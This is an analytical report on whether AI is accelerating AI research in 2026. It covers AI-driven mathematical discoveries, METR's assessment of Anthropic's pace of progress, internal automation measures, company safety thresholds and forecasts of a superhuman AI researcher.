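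Researchers could test whether taste in choosing problems is a missing part or another skill by varying only who chooses the problems. Experts and several generations of models would each pick problems for the same team of agents, with the same computing budget. The researchers would then measure how much the finished work reduced the cost of training a model to a fixed standard. Taste would be another skill if the models' choices led to slightly larger savings with each generation, and a missing part if their choices were no better for several generations and then suddenly matched the experts'.

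Wen and colleagues have already run something like one round of this experiment. Their agents recovered 97% of the gap when people gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached nearly three times the 23% that human researchers recovered. The directions therefore raised recovery by about 30 percentage points. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether this benefit shrinks gradually or disappears all at once.

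## What AI-driven discoveries show

The agents in those experiments mostly worked on questions that researchers had set as tests. In 2026, AI systems also solved previously unsolved problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics. These discoveries would be evidence of a critical threshold if they were arriving faster than a steady trend can explain, or if they were helping to build better AI.

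### How a discovery system works

Most discovery systems pair an unreliable source of ideas with a reliable check. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses this method to improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process:

1. A person writes instructions, supplies a first version of the program, and provides an evaluator, which is code that scores any new version.
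2. A language model receives some of the programs found so far and proposes changes to them.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and ranks them by score.
4. The system saves the best correct programs, while keeping some variety among them, and the next round builds on those.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection. Each round gives the language model better programs to start from, but the model doesn't change, so it doesn't get better at proposing changes.

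AlphaEvolve found a faster way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces in a kernel, a small routine that a chip runs over and over, in the software for Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind's announcement, quoted in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), said that this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, reports that AlphaEvolve has also worked on data-centre scheduling, circuit design and compiler-generated code. Gains there would lower the cost of computing rather than improve the models directly.

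People still do much of the work in the first step. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. If an evaluator leaves out a constraint, the search will favour programs that break it.

In mathematics, researchers can check results with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) tested AI agents that write Lean proofs on two collections of open problems. The best agent solved 9 of 353 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it solved the same Erdős problems but cost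 more on the hardest ones.

### The results of 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) places the tipping point in July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Those problems had known answers, but in January 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an open, though minor, Erdős problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), their previous apparent first was a problem that Erdős himself had solved in 1977.

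The first historically significant result came on May 20, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed on August 1.

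On October 6 OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the result rules out, for many optimisation problems, efficient methods that get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard technique does, unless all problems in the large class called NP are easy. The proof has a Lean certificate. OpenAI said a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

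On October 26 OpenAI released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps, and under the hypothesis, better methods could reduce the exponent only to some fixed fraction of n. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

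The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. This search had more human influence than the others. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) recounts that Alpöge steered it from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified every step with several proof checkers the day after the announcement.

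Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It found a space that can be stretched and bent into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not by a transformation that is smooth everywhere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of this counterexample. It is unclear how much people directed the work.

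A mathematician steered the autumn's most famous result, so human direction did not decline steadily over that period. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) examined a community record of AI work on Erdős problems, which included smaller ones, and found more entries for human-AI collaboration than for AI alone up to the end of June. Even a result from a one-line prompt can depend on experts who chose the problem, trained the model or checked the answer.

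### Counting discoveries

Famous results are poor evidence of a trend because companies announce successes but rarely failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". Long lists of open problems are better evidence because most of the lists were written before AI could solve any of the problems on them.

Thomas Bloom's website has the largest list of Erdős problems. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of its problems changed from "open" to "solved", or between five and six a month. The number of solved problems rose from 483 early in 2026 to 565 at the start of August, or about 12 to 14 a month. That is more than double the earlier rate, but AI may not explain all of the increase. Some problems were marked as solved because somebody rediscovered an old proof. The list was also growing, and a comment section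 that Bloom added in August 2025 brought in many more people.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* tried to date the solutions by the papers that contain them. The rate of solutions rose in 2026, but it had also risen in 2024, and the note has no explanation for the earlier rise. It treats the dates as very weak evidence because Bloom warns against using them this way.

Ben Green's list of 100 open problems has a steadier history, with 13 solutions from 2019 to 2025. Between December 2025 and mid-August 2026, people and AI systems settled two more and half of a third, with AI involved in two of the three cases. Counting the half as a full solution, that makes three in about seven and a half months, compared with just over one expected at the old rate. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, three or more would occur in a period of that length about 11% of the time. The list is too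 small to show a change in the rate by August.

Mathematicians' own papers provide a larger count. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected almost 33,000 mathematics papers posted between March 1 and August 20. They used an AI model to find those whose authors disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI, such as help with a proof.

| Month in 2026 | Papers with a substantive AI contribution | Share of all papers | Growth in share from the previous month |
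|---|---|---|---|
| March | 73 | 1.4% | – |
| April | 110 | 2.2% | 1.6-fold |
| May | 174 | 3.1% | 1.5-fold |
| June | 253 | 4.1% | 1.3-fold |
| July | 470 | 7.3% | 1.8-fold |
| August (to the 20th) | 632 | 14.1% | 1.9-fold |

The share grew tenfold in five months, and growth sped up in July and August, so the curve bends upwards at the end even on a logarithmic scale. But these figures measure how many mathematicians use AI and disclose it, which could rise quickly even if the models stayed the same. They also depend on what counts as substantive. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that almost the same share of August papers, about a quarter, acknowledged any use of AI, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

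All these counts stop before the autumn. Adding the October results would produce a very large spike, but its date would be partly arbitrary because OpenAI released 372 results at once and may have accumulated them over weeks or months.

### Rising ability and a stock of open problems

Steadily rising ability could produce the same surge in results. Each open problem is like one of the fixed bars described earlier, set at its own height. Suppose the difficulty of 1,000 open problems follows a bell curve, and AI ability rises by half a standard deviation every six months. If ability starts 3.5 standard deviations below the average problem, AI would solve about 1, 5, 17, 44, 92 and 150 problems in the next six half-years, even though its ability rises at a constant rate.

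Most open problems were still out of reach this year, as this explanation would predict. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October results came from attempts at about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 Erdős problems, which Bloom had chosen for difficulty and interest, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none.

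The Riemann hypothesis was proved in stages. In August an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude didn't prove it, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to be on the line, and to be of the simplest kind, from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that month that the company had tried other major problems without success so far. In October OpenAI's model proved that there are no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. The full proof came in November. These results came from different companies and involved different amounts of human help, so they are not directly comparable, but they look more like rapid incremental progress than a single leap.

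Many of the solved problems were also easier than their age suggests. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that mathematicians had forgotten many of the Erdős problems that AI solved, and that modest changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. The unit-distance problem was one of the exceptions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in two of the October solutions, although the problems had little in common. The model had combined existing tools very creatively, which suggests that people had already developed much of what the solutions required.

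Other mathematicians found the October results harder to reconcile with gradual progress. Tim Santens had considered the partial Riemann result "complete science fiction". The models exceeded experts' expectations, but a fast exponential trend could also do that if the experts had not been following it.

If the bell-curve explanation is right and ability improves steadily, growth in solutions should slow, which people could test. In the example, solutions more than quadruple from the first half-year to the second, but grow only 1.6-fold from the fifth to the sixth. If ability were accelerating, growth might not slow. In Jin and colleagues' table, growth slowed until June and then picked up. That might reflect accelerating ability, but more mathematicians were also taking up AI at the time. Running each new model on the same set of problems, at the same cost, would remove that uncertainty.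 Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark for this purpose, but only two of its problems have been solved so far, too few to show whether growth is slowing.

### Fields without a cheap check

Outside mathematics, the clearest surge in discoveries has been in software security. Researchers reported 9 vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in all of 2025 and 36 in less than half of 2026, about eight times the 2025 rate. By early August, reports for the encryption library OpenSSL were arriving at about eleven times the 2025 rate, and AI had found at least 18 of the 39 reported flaws. Security suits AI unusually well because a researcher can often test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly than the number reported, and most of the cURL flaws marked as found with AI were minor.

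Discoveries don't necessarily surge when results are easy to check. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found no clear change by August in the rate of improvement on seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the strength of a chess engine and the speed of training a small image classifier. It calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", because one research group had improved on the best known answers to all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. People may have spent much more on finding security flaws than on improving algorithms, or companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

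Adoption is uneven within mathematics too. AI made a substantive contribution to 11.7% of the papers in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements, but to only 2.2% of those on partial differential equations. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes the search for elliptic curves of high rank, a measure of how rich a curve's solutions in fractions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 by extending a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The main question, whether ranks have a limit, remains open, and no search of individual curves can answer it.

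Laboratory scientists test ideas with experiments, which may take months and cost far more than coming up with the ideas. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

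These are scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a funding cut. Still, simple arithmetic shows how AI could cause one. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI helps it generate forty instead of ten, the queue grows by thirty a month. The laboratory gains only if AI also helps it choose the better hypotheses or makes each test cheaper. AI research may face a similar queue, but a computer can at least run and score its experiments automatically.

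### Discoveries that improve AI

AlphaEvolve's kernel makes the next Gemini model cheaper to train, which a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not do. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so this creates a small feedback loop.

If software efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a 1% cut in training time is worth roughly three days of progress. AI would have to make about 110 such discoveries a year, with no overlap between them, to match that pace by itself. The 1% cut was one result from an early system, so it doesn't set a limit on what newer systems can do.

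OpenAI has reported a larger gain. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a component that helps a model produce text faster, and this raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%. The same chips could then do about 15% more AI labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in one of the growth models described earlier, this would raise total research input by about 7%. It isn't clear how much of the gain to credit to the AI, since managing a training run is different from inventing the method.

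AI's share is clearer in public competitions. In one, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. By August, AI had contributed five of the recorded improvements, which together made up a fairly small part of the total gain. In another, an AI system cut the 2.59-second record for training an image classifier by about 23%, which was not outstanding compared with earlier human records.

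The October result that seems most relevant to AI concerns matrix multiplication. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n to some power, and mathematicians have been lowering the best proven exponent since 1969. It fell from 2.81 to 2.38 by 1990, but improvements from 2010 to 2024 lowered it by only 0.0024. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a new bound of 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large. By the method AI Impacts used to measure jumps, this is about 700 years of progress at the rate since 2010, but only about six years at the rate between 1969 and 1990.

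Even so, it may not speed up AI training. The exponent describes what happens as matrices become enormous and ignores overhead that can outweigh the reduction in arithmetic at practical sizes. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some uses to emerge once mathematicians understand the ideas in them.

The publicly measured effect of AI discoveries on AI itself is therefore small, about 1% in one case and 15% in another, with no clear break in the records for training speed. The effect could be larger inside the companies, which have little reason to publish their best training methods. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 can help develop frontier models, so outsiders may be making fewer such discoveries than the company's own staff.

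## Measurements inside AI companies

Outsiders mostly can't see AI companies' training methods or unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of this evidence to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The result, METR's *Independent Assessment* of November 5, is the most direct public measurement of the feedback loop so far.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time from August 12 to October 29, and interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

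Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies let it use their models for free. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How much faster the models are improving

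METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The newer trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
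| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the team, from all the evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows how much the estimate also depends on the scale. For example, a new model might solve 80% of a set of tasks when its predecessor solved 60%. The implied gain in ability is small if the additional tasks are all about equally hard, but large if their difficulty varies widely. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The same scores are therefore compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling, which illustrates Lewis's objection to the y-axis.

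METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make 1.4 an underestimate of Anthropic's real acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change. But a jump alone no longer fits once the graph includes unreleased models, placed at the date when most employees could use them.

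But two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay suspects that each pair came from the same pretrained model. If so, the graph contains fewer independent models than it seems to. There could also have been a jump combined with a smaller change in slope, as discussed earlier for Mythos.

Most of the METR team settled on a figure of about two. Their conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and scores on Anthropic's benchmarks for such tasks are approaching the maximum.

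### Why METR credits AI with most of it

More computing power was the obvious alternative explanation. Steady growth in training compute can explain a steep line, but to explain a bend in the line, compute would have to have started growing faster around that time. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, so it could check, and it is confident that it can rule out such a speedup.

The same reasoning applies to hiring, which one Anthropic researcher named as probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the rate at which researchers find improvements takes four times as much labour. Since the old trend already included steady hiring, Anthropic would then need at least four times as many researchers as its old hiring trend implied. Hiring may well have contributed, but it is hard to see how it alone could have caused most of the speed-up.

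METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7.

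Readers can see little of the reasoning behind the 80% figure because, as Cotra notes, it was redacted. But one researcher's account suggests a mechanism. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they now try far more of them. METR mainly describes AI helping people in this way. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

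On this account, the pace had already doubled in late 2025, largely for other reasons, and was still double a year later, mostly because of AI. The original causes would have to have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could happen, because the gains from a new training method often shrink as researchers use up its easiest applications. Alternatively, the pace may have been below double at first and above it by October, which would be a much more important finding. The AECI scores cover too few models to show which happened.

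### A late-arriving change in training?

A comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) soon after METR's report offers a simpler explanation. Progress at the frontier became about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but most of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same factor. This change is visible in the public ECI without data from unreleased models.

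Each company seems to have sped up only once, at different times. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration a year later may have come from the same change in training, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

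This fits METR's view that AI was not the only important cause in late 2025. It also resembles gw's argument that OpenAI's faster pretraining gains since March 2026 came from catching up on neglected work. However, METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI. Outsiders without that data can only wait to see how Anthropic's slope changes. A delayed change in training would change the slope once, either permanently or temporarily, while a strengthening feedback loop would make it rise again.

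METR also says that the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's normal pace had been 20 points a year rather than 15, a pace of 29 would be 1.45 times as fast as normal instead of 1.9 times, and much less of the recent progress would need a new explanation.

### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It cut material including intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

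The most serious loss is probably the evidence on bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the disagreement over growth models is about such obstacles, especially whether a shortage of experiments will cancel the gains from cheap AI labour. METR may have seen relevant evidence, but economists cannot use it.

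Seeing the evidence might not settle the matter, though. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. METR also did not verify how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped a planned check of this before METR had reached any conclusion. METR discloses that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

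An earlier episode shows why outside review helps even under these conditions. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August, in the public version of a risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

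### Code, task shares and staff surveys

Anthropic has also published several figures that are easier to understand than AECI and look more dramatic. It reported in its June essay that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

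Neither figure measures research progress. An engineer may spend a morning deciding what a program should do, have Claude write it in ten minutes, and spend the afternoon checking it. Claude then counts as the author of all the code, although it did only part of the work. The average value of code also falls when it takes less effort to write, because people use it for things that were not worth doing before. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to the job for that long. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

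The gain may still be large. Kwa (2026) worked through several economic models and found that an eightfold increase in code implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity. In a Cobb-Douglas model, for example, if code has a weight of one-third among the inputs to research, eight times as much code doubles the output. The conclusion depends on new code being as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

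Anthropic's more ambitious automation index, published in September, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reported that the share Claude leads was 26% in August, up from below 1% in February.

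IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the level of automation. The evaluator rated more than 90% of the work as collaboration or higher, and none as fully autonomous.

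One reason to treat these figures with caution is that one copy of Claude judged the importance of another's contribution. They also don't translate directly into research speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at its old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Collaboration on the remaining tasks would add to that, but the index doesn't measure how much.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months does not show that ability is accelerating, because the index uses a fixed threshold. If the difficulty of the tasks follows a bell curve, a steady rise in ability that moved the index from 1% to 26% would bring it to about 85% in the following six months. The last few per cent would then come slowly, so the index would trace an S-curve even if ability rose at a constant rate.

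Staff surveys produce the largest estimates. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 research staff estimated that they got about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff were reporting about twelvefold gains from the best internal model, but they did so by clicking on emoji in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

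Even an accurate report of a twelvefold speedup might be a poor measure of the company's pace. A researcher who spends half the day coding and half thinking will finish only 1.8 times as fast if AI makes the coding twelve times faster. People may also consider only the tasks they give to AI when they report how much it helps. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes surveying people who clearly understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample. Their answers would still need adjusting for low-value work that nobody would have done without AI.

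METR had criticised an Anthropic survey before, in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. It found that a survey of model users provided little evidence about risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. The company was using the answers to argue that automation had not gone far, so flaws in such surveys can make automation seem either less or more advanced than it is.

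### Trials of developer speed

Part of METR's distrust of surveys comes from a randomised trial it published in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers carried out 246 tasks on software they knew well, and AI was randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The result applied to the tools of early 2025 and to people who already knew the code thoroughly, so it can't show how much AI helps now. The finding that skilled people could misjudge whether AI helped or hindered their own work has lasted better.

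Newer data in METR's February 2026 progress report (METR, 2026) pointed towards AI speeding up software developers, but the experiment had become harder to run. Many developers kept tasks out of the trial because they no longer wanted to do them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial understated the benefit. Surveys may therefore now overstate the benefit while trials understate it, with the true effect somewhere in the wide gap between their estimates.

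### Data from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published the length of real internal tasks that their models can complete. Naam showed that these lengths are far shorter than benchmark-based estimates. The gap with the original *AI 2027* scenario is even wider, at 111-fold for OpenAI and 114-fold for Google.

This could be consistent with Anthropic's picture of a model that leads a quarter of development work, because a large research project contains many short tasks. A model that is reliable only on jobs of ten or twenty minutes could lead a good share of the work if people divided it into pieces and combined the results. The two companies measured different things, and the OpenAI figure may be a better guide to how far AI is from running whole projects.

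The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding models has the same weakness as Anthropic's code counts. It shows how much the company uses the models, but staff may use them heavily on work of little value. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since March, which is closer to a measure of results but covers only one stage of training.

### Lines drawn by safety policies

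Companies use these measurements to decide when their own safety rules require them to do more. Under the policy Anthropic put into effect in July 2026, "dramatic acceleration" has two conditions. Automation must be a plausible cause, and the rate of progress must be at least double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.

Based on METR's assessment, Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed this line. In its filing to go public, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought that even the July models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

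The policy's wording leaves it open whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. METR's main estimate of the acceleration is 1.9, just under the threshold of two, but the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects. On the other hand, METR compared recent progress with the average rate over about a year and a half, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If that period included a slow stretch, the correct baseline is higher and Anthropic is further from the threshold. The second condition is easier to meet, since automation need only be a plausible cause of the acceleration, and METR thinks it caused most of it.

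OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also set their own capability thresholds. The table lists them as they appeared in the frameworks the companies published in April and September 2025, respectively.

| Company and line | What crosses it | Would a doubled pace be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Yes |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | The line concerns help to researchers, not pace |
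| OpenAI, "Critical" | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or an AI research scientist better than people | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Probably, depending on "substantially" |

The same pace could therefore cross one company's threshold and fall far short of another's. Google DeepMind also has a separate threshold for AI that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at a comparable cost. Thresholds based on full automation can come too late. In a related objection, METR said the argument in Anthropic's February risk report did not account for the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

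### Why a doubled pace may not sustain itself

These lines measure how fast progress is, whereas self-sustaining acceleration depends on whether the pace keeps rising without extra outside input. The earlier growth equation shows how different the two can be. Suppose that software efficiency normally triples each year, that hiring continues as before, and that β is 1, so each doubling of efficiency halves what the same researchers can achieve. Suppose also that a new AI model immediately doubles the pace of software progress, but later models provide no further help.

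| Time since the new model | Pace compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| At once | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 2 years | 1.1 times |

Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and progress gradually slows to the old trend. Software ends up one doubling ahead of where it would have been. A company in this position might cross Anthropic's threshold in the first month and be well below it by the sixth, without any runaway process.

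AI could hold the pace at double for a whole year only if its contribution to the research effort kept growing, in this example from a twofold boost to a sixfold one. So if AI did cause most of a year of doubled progress at Anthropic, that is better evidence of a working feedback loop than crossing the line would be. But METR thinks other causes were important at the start of that year, and Anthropic's computing power and staff grew throughout it. Some of the growth in research effort therefore came from outside the loop, and the loop might fade without it.

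A second assessment a year later, using the same method, could narrow this down. If AECI were again rising by about 29 points a year, Anthropic's rate of progress would have changed once and then held steady. If it were rising by 40 or 50, with compute and staff growing no faster than before, the feedback would probably be getting stronger. To make the comparison, METR would need the dates and scores of unreleased models, and readers would need Anthropic to redact less of it.

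## What forecasters and researchers expect

Forecasts combine benchmark trends, tests on research tasks, company data and growth models into a date or a probability, which no single study can do. But that evidence has gaps. Nobody has a good record of how well AI chooses research problems, for example, so forecasters have to guess. Forecasters also read the same few sources, and often one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed many of their minds at once.

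### The AI Futures Project's November update

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues at the project published new forecasts. From METR's estimates of a doubled pace and an 80% share for AI, they inferred that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of their scenario. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the group's most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

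The forecasters' main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

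They reached these dates by several methods, which treat feedback differently.

| Method | How it treats feedback | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI has enough research taste | No further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of tasks at each level of automation | No further acceleration | Late 2027 |
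| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | No further acceleration | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in how much uplift each ECI point adds | Each gain in ability helps research more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Assumes that software progress sustains itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | Simulates the feedback | February 2027 (median) |

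Extending current trends gives dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 without assuming a runaway process. The forecast does assume that the current pace will last, and AI is already responsible for much of that pace. In the growth model described earlier, a one-time boost from AI loses more than half its effect within six months as ideas get harder to find. A straight-line forecast therefore assumes that AI's contribution will keep growing, even though the method doesn't simulate feedback.

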